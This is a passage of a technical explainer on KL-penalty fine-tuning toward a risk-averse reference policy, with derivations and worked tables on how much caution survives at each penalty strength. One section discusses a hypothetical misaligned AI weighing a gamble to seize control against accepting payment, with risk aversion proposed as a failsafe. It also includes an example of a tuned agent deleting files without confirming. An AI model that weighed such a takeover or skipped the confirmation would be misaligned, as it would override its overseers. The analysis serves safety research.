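# KL regularization toward a risk-averse reference policy during reward fine-tuning

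## What is a cautious reference policy, and what is the KL penalty meant to do?

Language models first learn to continue text, then learn to behave in particular ways during later rounds of training called fine-tuning. In reinforcement learning, which is one kind of fine-tuning, the model produces an answer, a scoring rule gives it a number called the reward, and the training procedure makes high-reward answers more probable. Developers usually subtract from the reward a penalty that grows as the model's behavior moves away from that of an earlier model. They measure this distance with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, so the practice is called KL regularization. If the earlier model was cautious about risk, the penalty should preserve some of that caution while the new model learns to earn more reward.

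A policy is the set of probabilities with which a model chooses each possible response or action. If a model asked to pick between two investments chooses the safer one 80% of the time and the riskier one 20% of the time, those probabilities are its policy for that question. During fine-tuning, the reward may come from a program that checks whether code runs, from the money earned in a simulated market, or from a reward model, which is a second network trained to predict which answers people prefer. Developers penalize the model being trained for diverging from a reference policy, written pi_ref. According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the reference policy is most often the instruction-tuned model, which has already learned to follow requests, and sometimes a saved copy from an earlier stage of reinforcement learning.

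### Risk aversion as a preference over gambles

An agent can choose between $40 for sure and a coin flip that pays $100 or nothing. The coin flip pays $50 on average, so an agent that cares only about the average takes it. An agent that takes the $40 is risk-averse, meaning it prefers a sure or less variable payoff to a gamble with the same or a somewhat higher average.

Economists describe such preferences with a utility function u(w), which assigns a number to each level of wealth w. The agent picks the option with the highest average utility across its possible outcomes. When the function is concave, each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before it. Going from $0 to $40 then adds more than 40% of the utility that going from $0 to $100 would add, so the agent leans toward the certain payoff.

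The concave function that matters most here has constant absolute risk aversion (CARA):

u(w) = 1 - exp(-alpha w)

The coefficient alpha sets how strongly the curve bends. At alpha = 0.01 per dollar, the sure $40 has utility 1 - exp(-0.4), or about 0.330, and the coin flip has expected utility 0.5 × (1 - exp(-1)) + 0.5 × 0, or about 0.316, so the agent narrowly prefers the $40. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, calculate that the agent's certainty equivalent, the sure amount it would find exactly as good as the coin flip, is about $38. The agent would therefore flip the coin if the sure amount were $37. It also prefers a 75% chance of $600 to a sure $5, so an agent with this level of CARA is far from refusing every bet.

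"Constant" means that the agent's risk aversion doesn't depend on its wealth. Adding the same existing fortune to every outcome multiplies every exponential term by the same factor, so the ranking of the options doesn't change. A CARA agent with a million dollars therefore makes the same choices as one with a single dollar. The size of the gamble, however, matters a great deal. With alpha at one millionth instead of one hundredth, the agent is roughly indifferent between $1,000 for sure and a coin flip for $2,001 or nothing, so it is very nearly risk neutral at that scale. It is still extremely averse to gambles over hundreds of millions, which a test with small prizes can easily miss.

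A language model's answers also vary from one run to the next, so its risk aversion shows up as a probability of choosing the safe option. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (Wang, Li and Chen, 2025) uses a standard model of noisy choice for this. In the form used below, the log-odds of the risky option over the safe one (the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities) equal kappa times the difference in expected utility, where kappa is the policy's choice sensitivity. In the $40 example the difference is -0.0136, so a policy with kappa = 100 has log-odds of about -1.36 and takes the coin flip roughly one time in five. With kappa = 10 it takes the flip 47% of the time, and with kappa = 1,000 almost never. These policies all have the same utility function, but an observer who saw only a few choices from the kappa = 10 policy would probably not call it risk-averse.

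Real models differ in how well a utility function describes their choices. Wang and colleagues fitted many families of utility functions to the choices of six small open models. The best fit predicted 94% of the choices of one instruction-tuned Llama model, but only 70% of those of the same model before instruction tuning. "Risk aversion of alpha" is therefore a fair summary of how some reference policies behave but only a loose one for others.

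### The objective

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty looks for the policy pi that makes this quantity as large as possible:

expected reward - beta × KL(pi, pi_ref)

The KL divergence is the average log-ratio of the new policy's probabilities to the reference's, taken over what the new policy does:

KL(pi, pi_ref) = sum over responses y of pi(y) × log[pi(y) / pi_ref(y)]

KL divergence is measured in nats when it is computed with natural logarithms. It is zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. Beta, the penalty strength, is the amount of reward a policy must gain to offset one nat of divergence, so a larger beta keeps the policy closer to the reference.

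To see the trade-off in the coin flip, suppose the reference policy chooses the gamble 20% of the time, about as often as the kappa = 100 policy does, and the reward is the dollars won. Three candidate policies then score as follows.

| Policy | Average reward | KL from reference | Objective at beta = 10 | Objective at beta = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gambles 20% of the time (the reference) | 42 | 0 | 42.0 | 42.0 |
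| Gambles 50% of the time | 45 | 0.22 | 42.8 | 44.8 |
| Always gambles | 50 | 1.61 | 33.9 | 48.4 |

At beta = 10, the even split scores highest of the three policies, and always gambling scores lower than keeping the reference policy. At beta = 1, always gambling scores highest by a wide margin. At any beta, the best possible policy is the reference with its probabilities reweighted by reward.

The order of the two arguments matters because the divergence averages over the new policy's actions. The penalty is large when the new policy often does something the reference rarely did, and small when the new policy only stops doing something the reference did occasionally. The penalty therefore does little to preserve an occasional cautious habit. Suppose the reference asks for confirmation before 10% of its actions, and the new policy never asks but otherwise keeps the reference's proportions.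 The divergence is log(1/0.9), or about 0.11 nats. If the new policy instead always did something the reference did 1% of the time, the divergence would be 4.6 nats.

In practice, the training program samples a response from the new policy and compares the probabilities that the two models give to each token (a word or piece of a word) in it, rather than summing over all possible responses. It typically adds the reward once, at the end of the response, and applies part of the penalty at each token.

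Developers adopted the KL penalty mainly because reward models make mistakes, and a policy that maximizes the learned reward alone may exploit them, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. They did not adopt it to keep models risk-averse. Lambert lists signs of over-optimization: repeated text, sudden switches of language, and mathematical reasoning that reads well but ends in a badly wrong answer. The reference policy helps guard against these failures because it already writes fluently and follows instructions. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), staying near it also keeps the new policy close to the region covered by the reward model's training data.

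Preserving caution is thus a second use for the KL penalty, which was designed for another purpose and has no special setting for caution. It measures a loss of hedging in the same unit as a change in which adjectives the model uses. Lambert reports that most implementations of reinforcement learning from human feedback use the penalty as of 2026, but *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) cites several recent projects that got better performance without it. That gives a developer who cares only about task scores a good reason to set beta to zero.

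### What "cautious" can mean

A model can be cautious in quite different ways, and researchers use "risk-averse" for more than one of them.

Researchers measure risk aversion over gambles by offering a model many sure amounts against the same gamble and finding the amount at which it switches, called its certainty equivalent. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) used a coin flip for 20 tokens (here an invented currency) or nothing, which pays 10 on average. The certainty equivalent of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was 7.57 tokens. GPT-5.6's was 9.49, which the researchers count as risk-neutral given the spacing of their offers.

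Safety caution is a safety-tuned model's tendency to refuse, hedge or ask before acting. It differs from risk aversion, since a model can be very cautious in this sense and still take every favorable coin flip. The two are easy to confuse when measuring them. For example, Mikaelson and colleagues describe Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 as extremely risk-averse and point to its very high refusal rate. A refusal to choose between two lotteries is some evidence of safety caution, but it does not show which sure amount the model would have accepted.

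"Risk-averse" can also mean avoiding rare bad outputs. *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) uses the term this way. It aims to improve results on the prompts where a model scores worst, and the trained model earned a higher average reward than the baselines on those prompts. The risk here is the developers' and concerns how the model's scores are distributed. The model never has to choose between a sure payoff and a gamble, so the result doesn't indicate how it would choose.

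Evidence about one of these is not necessarily evidence about another. Reward training may change a safety-tuned model's attitude to gambles without changing whether it refuses dangerous requests, or the reverse. Similarly, Mikaelson and colleagues caution that answers to the lottery questions in their benchmark may not predict behavior in more autonomous, safety-relevant settings.

It is uncertain whether risk attitudes transfer even from one kind of gamble to another. GPT-5.6 Sol was almost exactly risk-neutral over tokens, yet it gave up about 8% of the average payoff to avoid a gamble worth $10 million. Claude Opus 5 valued a token gamble at 9.10 when playing for itself and at 7.98 when choosing for a person.

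Instruction tuning does not reliably produce a risk-averse reference policy. On a 13-question scale of financial risk tolerance, Wang and colleagues found that the instruction-tuned versions of two small models scored a few points lower than the base versions, but all four stayed in the "average" band. Recent large models are close to risk-neutral on small gambles, so a developer who wants a clearly risk-averse reference will probably have to make one.

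Dhoot and colleagues tried to produce such models by training four open models on a written description of a CARA character, with alpha at 0.01. The training worked much better on Google's Gemma models than on Alibaba's Qwen models. It also unintentionally raised all four models' preference for immediate reward. A KL penalty toward one of these models would help preserve that side effect along with the risk aversion.

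### Why anyone wants the risk aversion to last

The most developed case comes from Thornley and MacAskill, in Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026). They imagine a misaligned AI, one with goals its developers did not intend, that gives itself a 50% chance of seizing control of everything. If it is risk-neutral about resources, it would cooperate only if offered more than half of everything. If it instead has CARA utility with alpha = 0.01 over its own wealth, total control has a utility of at most 1, so a 50% chance of it is worth at most 0.5. The AI would then prefer a payment of about $394, even if it thought there was only a 51% chance that the humans would pay. Developers would still try to give the AI good goals, but risk aversion would be a failsafe that let them buy its cooperation cheaply if they failed.

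Proponents of the argument acknowledge its limits. Even a risk-averse AI would rebel if it were nearly certain of success, and one with too high an alpha would rather steal $10 with near certainty than earn a larger but less certain wage. The most serious doubt is whether risk aversion learned on small gambles would carry over to an opportunity to take over the world, which no one can safely include in training. Thornley and MacAskill suggest several ways to instill risk aversion, including paying AIs according to the reward they earn. Whichever method a developer uses, the risk aversion has to survive later training.

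That later training usually optimizes for the average result. In the example of the $40 and the coin flip, if the reward equals the money won, the gamble is worth $50 on average and the sure option $40, so the reward pushes the policy toward the gamble and only the penalty holds it back. How much of the original caution is left depends on the balance between the reward and the penalty.

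## Why is the best policy under the penalty a reweighted copy of the reference policy?

The best policy under the penalty, written pi*, is an exponential reweighting of the reference policy. Each response's probability under pi* is its reference probability times exp(reward / beta), divided by the total of these products over all responses so that the probabilities sum to one. The reference's caution carries over into pi* because the reward can only scale the probabilities that the reference already gives.

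### Deriving the optimum

For a single prompt, the objective is

J(pi) = sum over y of pi(y) × r(y) - beta × sum over y of pi(y) × log[pi(y) / pi_ref(y)]

Since r(y) equals beta × log[exp(r(y) / beta)], both terms fit inside one logarithm:

J(pi) = -beta × sum over y of pi(y) × log[pi(y) / (pi_ref(y) × exp(r(y) / beta))]

The denominator would itself be a policy if it summed to one over all responses. Its actual sum is

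Z = sum over y of pi_ref(y) × exp(r(y) / beta)

so dividing it by Z gives a proper policy:

pi*(y) = pi_ref(y) × exp(r(y) / beta) / Z

Writing the denominator as Z × pi*(y) and moving Z out of the logarithm leaves

J(pi) = beta × log Z - beta × KL(pi, pi*)

The first term doesn't depend on pi, and the second is zero only when pi equals pi*, so pi* is the unique best policy and its score is beta × log Z. Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues give this derivation in *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026). They assume that the reference and candidate policies give positive probability to the same responses, that each response is a complete answer, and that Z is finite, which it may not be when rewards have no upper limit.

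*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the same formula using calculus. At the optimum, r(y) - beta × log[pi*(y) / pi_ref(y)] has the same value for every response. If it were higher for one response than for another, moving a little probability from the second to the first would raise the objective.

### An example with three responses

Suppose a user asks a model to clear old files from a server. The model can ask for confirmation (reward 1), move the files to an archive (reward 2) or delete them immediately (reward 4). The reference policy is cautious and usually asks.

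| Penalty strength | Asks first | Archives | Deletes at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 70% | 25% | 5% |
| beta = 10 | 67.1% | 26.5% | 6.5% |
| beta = 2 | 52.4% | 30.8% | 16.8% |
| beta = 1 | 29.4% | 28.5% | 42.1% |
| beta = 0.25 | 0.01% | 0.17% | 99.8% |

At beta = 2, the three multipliers are exp(0.5), exp(1) and exp(2), or about 1.65, 2.72 and 7.39. Multiplying them by the reference probabilities gives 1.154, 0.680 and 0.369. These add up to Z = 2.203, and dividing by Z gives the percentages in the table. The resulting policy scores 1.58 on the objective. The unchanged reference scores 1.40, and a policy that always deletes the files scores -1.99, because the penalty for its divergence of 3 nats is larger than the extra reward.

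The odds of deleting rather than asking rise from 1 in 14 to about 1 in 3. In general, the log-odds between any two responses, including a gamble and a sure payoff, change by the difference in their rewards divided by beta, whatever other responses are available.

Adding the same amount to every reward therefore doesn't change the best policy. Yamashita and colleagues point out that multiplying all rewards and beta by the same factor doesn't change it either. So if a developer reports using "beta = 0.1" without giving the scale of the rewards, readers can infer little about how much caution to expect.

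### Very strong and very weak penalties

As beta grows, every multiplier approaches one, so pi* approaches the reference. When beta shrinks toward zero, pi* concentrates all its probability on the response with the highest reward, provided the reference gives that response nonzero probability.

Responses that tie for the highest reward keep the relative probabilities they had in the reference, which matters for pass/fail rewards. Suppose a grader gives full marks both for asking first and for deleting at once. Asking then stays 14 times as likely as deleting at any positive beta. At beta = 0 the reference drops out of the objective, and any split between the tied responses is equally good. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* warns that training without the penalty can end in mode collapse, where the policy puts all its probability on one top-scoring response.

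A response with zero reference probability stays at zero under any multiplier. Cautious models almost never give reckless actions exactly zero probability, though, so this doesn't guarantee that the tuned policy will avoid them. Language models compute probabilities with a softmax function, which exponentiates each token's score and so gives every token at least a tiny chance. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that a reference with no zeros leads to an optimum with no zeros, and treats this as protection against collapse. But the same property also keeps reckless responses possible. If the reference gives a harmful response a one-in-a-million chance, a reward advantage of 13.8 × beta makes it as likely as a response the reference almost always gives. At beta = 0.05, that advantage is only 0.69.

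### The penalty as Bayesian inference

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets the formula as a case of Bayes' rule, which combines a prior belief with new evidence. The reference policy is the prior, exp(reward / beta) is the evidence, and pi* is the updated belief. In the file example, the prior probability of deleting at once is 5%, and at beta = 2 the evidence favors deleting over asking by a factor of about 4.5.

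Korbak and colleagues offer this as an explanation of why the penalty works. A policy that maximizes reward alone would produce only the single highest-scoring text, even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. They consider that a defect, partly because a full range of answers can also indicate the model's uncertainty. They add that generative distributional control, which matches a target distribution without maximizing any reward, performs comparably. They conclude that the penalty succeeds because of the matching rather than the reward maximization.

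They also acknowledge that their account offers little guidance on choosing training settings. This is a serious gap for anyone trying to preserve caution, because beta determines how strongly the reward counts as evidence, and Bayes' rule doesn't supply a value for it.

Alignment researchers who discussed the paper online disagreed about whether the Bayesian reading matters. Some objected that the best action is rarely a random one, so a fully trained model should usually pick whichever output looks best, and a developer who wants varied answers should reward variety directly. They saw the penalty as mainly useful during training, because it keeps the model exploring and slows its drift enough for the reward model to remain reliable. Others replied that developers may never have a reward they can fully trust, so the final policy should retain some of the human knowledge and values that the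 reference contains and the reward leaves out.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) accepts the Bayesian result for training that runs to convergence, but argues that an explicit penalty differs little in practice from stopping training once the policy reaches a chosen KL divergence. It cites experiments by Gao and colleagues in which the penalty increased the proxy reward at a given divergence but not the true reward.

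This disagreement matters for preserving caution when the reward omits it. If the penalty only slows the drift, long enough training will remove the caution, but if the penalty also determines where training ends, some caution can survive indefinitely. The formula supports the second possibility, as long as the reference and beta stay fixed and training reaches pi*.

### Limited models

The derivation assumes the policy can be any probability distribution, but a real model can only represent the policies that some setting of its weights produces. *Towards Efficient and Exact Optimization of Language Model Alignment* (Ji, Lu and colleagues, 2024) cites a proof that models which generate one token at a time cannot represent every distribution of the form of pi*.

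If no available policy equals pi*, maximizing the objective means finding the one with the smallest KL(pi, pi*), which may still be far from pi*. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) demonstrates this with bigram models, which choose each token based only on the previous one. Outputs were either valid or invalid, and beta was 0.02, small enough that pi* is practically the reference restricted to valid outputs. Across eight random base models, the trained policies produced valid outputs 99.6% of the time but had lost nearly all their variety. Their average distance from the ideal distribution was 0.70, on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap. The best bigram models by that measure reached 0.36.

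The result follows from the relative sizes of the reward and the KL penalty. Each invalid output lowers the reward by one unit, which equals the penalty for 50 nats of divergence at beta = 0.02. A policy that repeats a few reliably valid outputs incurs a much smaller penalty for its lack of variety. Large language models are much more flexible than bigram models, so the damage should be smaller, but the same pressure could remove a cautious habit even when the optimal policy, pi*, would keep it.

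### What PPO, GRPO and DPO aim at

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) subtracts beta × log[pi(y) / pi_ref(y)] from the reward of each sampled response, then raises the probability of responses that did better than expected. It also clips each update to limit how much the probabilities change. Clipping compares the policy with the version that produced the latest samples, not with the reference, so many small updates can still take the policy far from a cautious reference. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes PPO as one approximate way to optimize the penalized objective, with possible errors in sampling and in deciding which tokens earned the reward.

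Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) samples several responses to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. A standard deviation of 0.1 multiplies every difference by ten, which is equivalent to dividing beta by ten, so the effective strength of the penalty varies by prompt. Some versions also measure divergence from a recent copy of the policy instead of the original model. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) does this with beta = 0.04 in experiments that train models from scratch. Such a penalty stabilizes training but doesn't keep the policy close to a cautious reference.

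*What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) finds that GRPO doesn't converge to an exponentially reweighted copy of the reference policy, even when the reference is fixed. To do so, it would have to subtract the group's average reward without dividing by the standard deviation, and penalize the KL divergence directly.

The second change is necessary because of how GRPO estimates the divergence. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) compares two common estimates, K1 and K3. Either can be subtracted from the reward or added to the training loss. K1, the simplest estimate, is the log-ratio log[pi / pi_ref] for each sampled token. K3, the usual choice in GRPO, is pi_ref/pi - 1 - log[pi_ref/pi].

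| Estimate | Where it enters | Correct gradient for whole responses? | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | Reward | Yes | Stable |
| K1 | Loss | No | Unstable |
| K3 | Reward | No | Collapsed |
| K3 | Loss | No | Stable |

When the samples come from the current policy, K1 in the loss has an average gradient of zero. It adds noise without pulling the policy toward the reference, so it does nothing to preserve the reference policy's caution.

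K3 in the loss does pull toward the reference, but its average gradient at each token is that of KL(pi_ref, pi), with the arguments swapped. That divergence grows without limit as the new policy abandons something the reference does, so it protects a cautious habit much better. In the file example at beta = 0.25, a policy optimized with the swapped penalty still asks first 5.8% of the time, compared with 0.01% for pi*. (This treats each response as a single choice and leaves the rewards unnormalized.)

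The two orders of the KL divergence nearly agree while the policy remains near the reference. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) reports similar trade-offs between reward and divergence under different KL estimates for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model trained on math problems. It attributes the similarity to this near agreement and suggests that the two orders may lead to different results in long runs.

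Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of responses, one preferred to the other, and needs no separate reward model. It starts from the formula for pi*, solved for the reward:

r(y) = beta × log[pi*(y) / pi_ref(y)] + beta × log Z

Z is the same for both responses in a pair, so it cancels in the difference between their rewards. DPO replaces pi* with the policy being trained and adjusts that policy until the reward differences predict which responses people preferred.

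Ji and colleagues show that this substitution isn't exact. With enough sampled responses and graded preferences, DPO minimizes KL(pi*, pi), whereas optimizing the penalized objective minimizes KL(pi, pi*). Both lead to pi* if the model can represent it. If it can't, DPO tends to spread probability over all the likely responses under pi*, as well as poor responses in between, while the penalized objective tends to concentrate it on the main ones. Their alternative, efficient exact optimization (EXO), samples several responses and minimizes KL(pi, pi*) over them directly. It outperformed DPO and PPO in their tests on summarization, dialogue and instruction following.

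### Training that stops early

The derivation also shows that if training stops before the policy reaches pi*, the objective falls short of its maximum by beta × KL(pi, pi*). *Provable Benefits of Regularization* (2026) proves the same result for tasks with several steps, where the divergences add up over the situations the policy encounters. At beta = 0.02, a policy 5 nats away from pi* falls only 0.1 units of reward short of the maximum, so a developer watching the training curve could easily think the run had finished.

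Weak penalties also act slowly. In a simplified model of GRPO-style training, *Rate or Fate?* (2026) finds that the penalty pulls the log-odds of bad responses back toward their value under the reference policy at a rate of beta times the remaining gap. Cutting beta to a tenth makes this pull ten times slower.

Training usually starts from the reference, so a short run tends to end between the reference and pi*. In the file example at beta = 0.25, a model that still asks for confirmation 40% of the time has probably not trained for long. More training at the same beta would remove nearly all of that caution.

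## How much risk aversion survives at a given penalty strength?

Fine-tuning under a KL penalty of strength beta raises the log-odds of choosing a risky option over a safe one by the difference in their expected rewards divided by beta. The policy stays cautious when the reference policy's log-odds against the risky option are large compared with that shift. The same beta can therefore preserve nearly all of a policy's caution on one gamble and almost none on another.

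The shift follows from taking logarithms of the formula for pi*, as *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* does, and subtracting the safe option's log-probability from the risky option's:

log-odds under pi* = log-odds under pi_ref + [r(risky) - r(safe)] / beta

Only a reward that distinguishes the safe option from the risky one can therefore protect caution or wear it away.

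Two options are enough for the calculation, even though a language model can word the same choice in many ways. *Rate or Fate?* splits the KL divergence into one part for the balance between two classes of response and further parts for the mix of responses within each class. If every wording of a choice earns the same reward, the best policy keeps the reference policy's mix within each class and changes only the balance between the classes.

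The predictions about gambles below are mathematical consequences of the formula, not published findings. They describe a policy that has finished training and reached pi*.

### The $40 choice at different penalty strengths

Suppose the reward is 1 per $100 won. The sure $40 then earns 0.4, and a coin flip for $100 or nothing earns 0.5 on average, a difference of 0.1. (The average is the right reward to use because the policy chooses only whether to flip the coin.) Suppose also that the reference policy takes the coin flip 5% of the time, a log-odds of -2.94.

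| Penalty strength | Shift in log-odds | Chance of gambling | KL from reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0 | 5% | 0 |
| beta = 0.1 | 1 | 12.5% | 0.04 |
| beta = 0.05 | 2 | 28% | 0.28 |
| beta = 0.034 | 2.94 | 50% | 0.83 |
| beta = 0.02 | 5 | 89% | 2.31 |

The policy reaches even odds when 0.1 / beta equals 2.94, or at a beta of 0.034. If the reference gambles a tenth as often, 0.5% of the time, its log-odds are -5.29 and the policy reaches even odds at a beta of 0.019. Cutting the reference's gambling by a factor of ten therefore only lets the developer cut beta by a bit less than half.

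The log-odds change linearly with 1/beta. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) treats the optimal policies at different penalty strengths as an exponential family with 1/beta as its parameter. In the example, lowering beta from 0.1 to 0.05 adds one nat to the log-odds, while lowering it by nearly the same amount again, to just above zero, adds vastly more. A developer who tries evenly spaced values of beta could easily miss the range where the caution disappears.

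The size of the stakes matters even more. If the choice is between $4,000 and a coin flip for $10,000, at the same reward per dollar, the expected rewards differ by 10, which shifts the log-odds of gambling by 100 nats at beta = 0.1. For the tuned policy to gamble only 5% of the time, the reference would have to gamble with a probability of about 2 in 10^45, which is too small for any test to verify.

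Keeping some risk aversion also means accepting less reward. At beta = 0.1, the tuned policy earns about 0.41 on the original choice, while always gambling would earn 0.5. *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) makes the general point that under a strong penalty, an algorithm can do very well on the penalized objective and still fall well short of the highest available reward.

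### A blend of the old utility and the reward

A single gamble doesn't reveal what happens to the policy's attitude to risk in general. For that, it helps to describe the reference with the model of noisy choice that Wang and colleagues use, known as a random-utility model:

log-odds under pi_ref = kappa × (E[u(risky)] - E[u(safe)])

With CARA utility at alpha = 0.01, the sure $40 has 0.0136 more expected utility than the coin flip. With a kappa of 216, this difference gives the log-odds of -2.94 in the example.

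Now suppose that the reward depends on the outcome x, as it does when the reward is money won. Adding the shift from training gives

log-odds under pi* = E[v(risky)] - E[v(safe)], where v(x) = kappa × u(x) + r(x) / beta

The tuned policy is still a random-utility chooser, but its utility function is v, a blend of the reference's utility and the reward. Kappa sets the weight on the reference's utility, and 1/beta the weight on the reward. The same holds for any number of options if the reference picks each one with probability proportional to exp(kappa × expected utility).

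The blend shows that the policy at beta = 0.02 has lost less of its caution than the table suggests. Its certainty equivalent for the coin flip has risen only from $38 to $41, and a risk-neutral policy's would be $50. The policy takes the coin flip 89% of the time instead of 5% because the $40 offer was close to the point where the reference was indifferent. A small change in preferences was therefore enough to reverse the usual choice. If the offer had been $45, the tuned policy would still usually have taken the money.

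Other tests can miss the change. Wang and colleagues built one of their two sets of lottery questions from pairs with the same expected value, because this isolates risk preference. If the reward is proportional to money, both options in such a pair earn the same expected reward, so training leaves the log-odds between them unchanged. At any positive beta, a policy could come to accept almost every favorable gamble and still show its original risk aversion on this test. To detect the loss, a developer needs questions in which the riskier option also pays more on average, like many of those in the other set.

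### What remains at each level of wealth

Economists measure absolute risk aversion at wealth x as -u''(x) / u'(x), where u' is the slope of the utility function and u'' is the rate at which the slope changes. Under CARA, this equals alpha at every level of wealth.

Let the reward be linear in money, r(x) = c × x. A straight line adds to the slope of the blend but not to its curvature, so v'(x) = kappa × u'(x) + c / beta, while v''(x) = kappa × u''(x). Dividing the new risk aversion by the old gives the share that survives:

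surviving share at x = kappa × u'(x) / [kappa × u'(x) + c / beta]

In the example, c is 0.01 and the slope of the CARA function is 0.01 × exp(-0.01x). At beta = 0.1, the reward's contribution, c / beta, is 0.1 at every level of wealth. The old utility contributes 2.16 at $0, but 0.015 at $500 and 0.0001 at $1,000.

| Penalty strength | Share at $0 | Share at $100 | Share at $500 | Share at $1,000 | Wealth at which half survives |
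|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| beta = 1 | 99.5% | 99% | 59% | 1% | $538 |
| beta = 0.1 | 96% | 89% | 13% | 0.1% | $307 |
| beta = 0.02 | 81% | 61% | 3% | 0.02% | $146 |
| beta = 0.01 | 68% | 44% | 1.4% | 0.01% | $77 |

Risk aversion therefore disappears first where the stakes are highest. The reference would pay about 50 cents to avoid a coin flip that wins or loses $10, regardless of its wealth. At beta = 0.1, the tuned policy would pay about 48 cents with no wealth, 6 cents at $500 and 0.05 cents at $1,000.

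A stronger penalty pushes the problem to higher stakes, but slowly. The last column of the table equals (1 / alpha) × log(kappa × alpha × beta / c), so making beta ten times larger adds only $230.

This is a serious problem for the aim of Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs*, which is to make a gamble on seizing control unattractive however large the prize. The report recommends CARA partly because CARA utility has an upper limit. A CARA agent can therefore prefer $500 for sure to a 50% chance of any sum, and the reference policy in the example does, with log-odds of about -107 for choosing the gamble. Adding a linear reward removes the upper limit. At beta = 0.1, the tuned policy prefers the gamble once the prize exceeds about $3,100. At beta = 1, the threshold is about $22,300. It keeps growing in proportion to beta, but no finite penalty removes it.

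The reference policy's certainty equivalent for a coin flip between $1 million and nothing is $69. The tuned policy's at beta = 0.1 is about $498,900, only $1,080 less than the average payout. No coin flip between a prize and nothing would get a larger discount, because the old utility contributes at most kappa to the blend, however large the prize. At the small stakes developers can afford to test, the tuned policy would look almost unchanged from the reference.

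### How far this depends on the model of choice

In the random-utility model, a more risk-averse chooser can be more likely to take a gamble, and this known flaw affects these numbers. *Stochastic Monotonicity and Random Utility Models* (2024) gives an example in which a CARA chooser with kappa = 50 picks between 2 for sure and a coin flip between 10 and 1. The chooser takes the coin flip 8% of the time when alpha, its risk aversion, is 1 and 46% of the time when alpha is 5. At alpha = 5, the utility function is so flat above 1 that the two options have nearly the same expected utility, and the choice is close to random. *Discrete Choice under Risk with Limited Consideration* (2019) finds the same pattern for a broad family of utility functions. As risk aversion rises, the chance of choosing the riskier option first falls and then rises again.

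The flaw also undermines CARA's independence from existing wealth. Adding $500 to every outcome of the $40 choice doesn't change which option the reference prefers, but it shrinks the difference in utility by a factor of about 150. The reference then gambles 49.5% of the time instead of 5%. So in this model, the tuned policy has so little risk aversion at high wealth partly because the reference already barely favored the safe option there.

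A more risk-averse reference may therefore lose its risk aversion at a lower wealth. With kappa still at 216 and beta at 0.1, the wealth at which half the risk aversion survives falls from $307 to $94 when alpha rises from 0.01 to 0.05.

A reference could instead compare certainty equivalents in dollars, with log-odds proportional to the difference between them, and its resistance would not fade at high wealth. If it also gambles 5% of the time in the $40 choice, about 94% of the discount it applies to a gamble's average payout remains at beta = 0.1, whatever the stakes. Even so, the tuned policy would value the coin flip for $1 million at about $32,000 instead of $69. Both models therefore predict that a linear reward undoes the refusal of very large gambles, but how much risk aversion remains at moderate stakes depends heavily on which model is more accurate.

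There is little evidence for either. In Wang and colleagues' fits to six small models, CARA utility predicted between 51% and 72% of choices on questions with different expected values, where guessing would get about half right. The fit is probably better when a developer has deliberately made the reference risk-averse. After the researchers used DPO to train the six models toward CARA targets, the models agreed with the target on roughly 86% to 96% of new questions. The fitted sensitivities, which run from about 0.2 to 56, can't be compared with the kappa of 216 because they apply to utility functions with different units.

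### Rewards with limits, and rewards that aren't money

Many training rewards are bounded. If they all lie within a range of width 1, training can't move any log-odds by more than 1 / beta. At beta = 0.1 the limit is 10 nats, which multiplies the odds by at most about 22,000. An action that the reference policy takes one time in a million could then be taken at most about 2% of the time after training. At beta = 0.05 the limit is 20 nats and the same action could become nearly certain, so the limit is only useful when the penalty is fairly strong.

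Limiting rewards makes a large difference at high stakes. The reference policy has log-odds of -107 for trading $500 for a coin flip on an enormous prize, so a 10-nat shift would still leave it strongly favoring the $500. However large the prize, a reward limited in this way could reverse the choice only if beta fell below about 0.009.

The linear case is also unusual because task rewards are rarely proportional to real-world resources. A model trained to fix software or prove theorems is rewarded for working code or valid proofs, and it is unclear how that reward relates to money or computing power. The formula gives the shift only for choices that training rewards. How the shift carries over to offers of real money depends on how the network generalizes, which can't be derived from a formula for pi*.

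Pass/fail rewards can reduce or reinforce the model's caution, depending on the pass mark. Suppose a trading task gives a reward of 1 if the model ends with at least $75 and 0 otherwise. The sure $40 always fails and the coin flip passes half the time, so training at beta = 0.1 raises the chance of gambling from 5% to 89%. If the pass mark is $30 instead, the sure option always passes, and the chance of gambling falls to about 1 in 2,800.

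Forethought notes in its report that when returns can take only two values, there are no risks to balance, so the best policy maximizes its chance of success whatever its attitude to resources. But most pass/fail training adds length penalties and similar adjustments, and Forethought expects rewards to become more graded as training covers more economically valuable tasks, such as running a profitable business. If that happens, the linear case will become a better approximation. A developer could avoid the problem by making the reward concave in money, since v would then keep its curvature at high stakes.

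### Other kinds of caution

A similar calculation works for any trait that varies between responses, including safety caution. Let s(y) be a score for the trait, such as 1 if the response asks for confirmation and 0 if it doesn't, and let w(y) = exp(r(y) / beta) be the multiplier from exponential reweighting. The average of s under the best policy is

E*[s] = E_ref[s × w] / E_ref[w]

Subtracting the reference's own average, E_ref[s], gives the change:

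E*[s] - E_ref[s] = Cov_ref(s, w) / E_ref[w]

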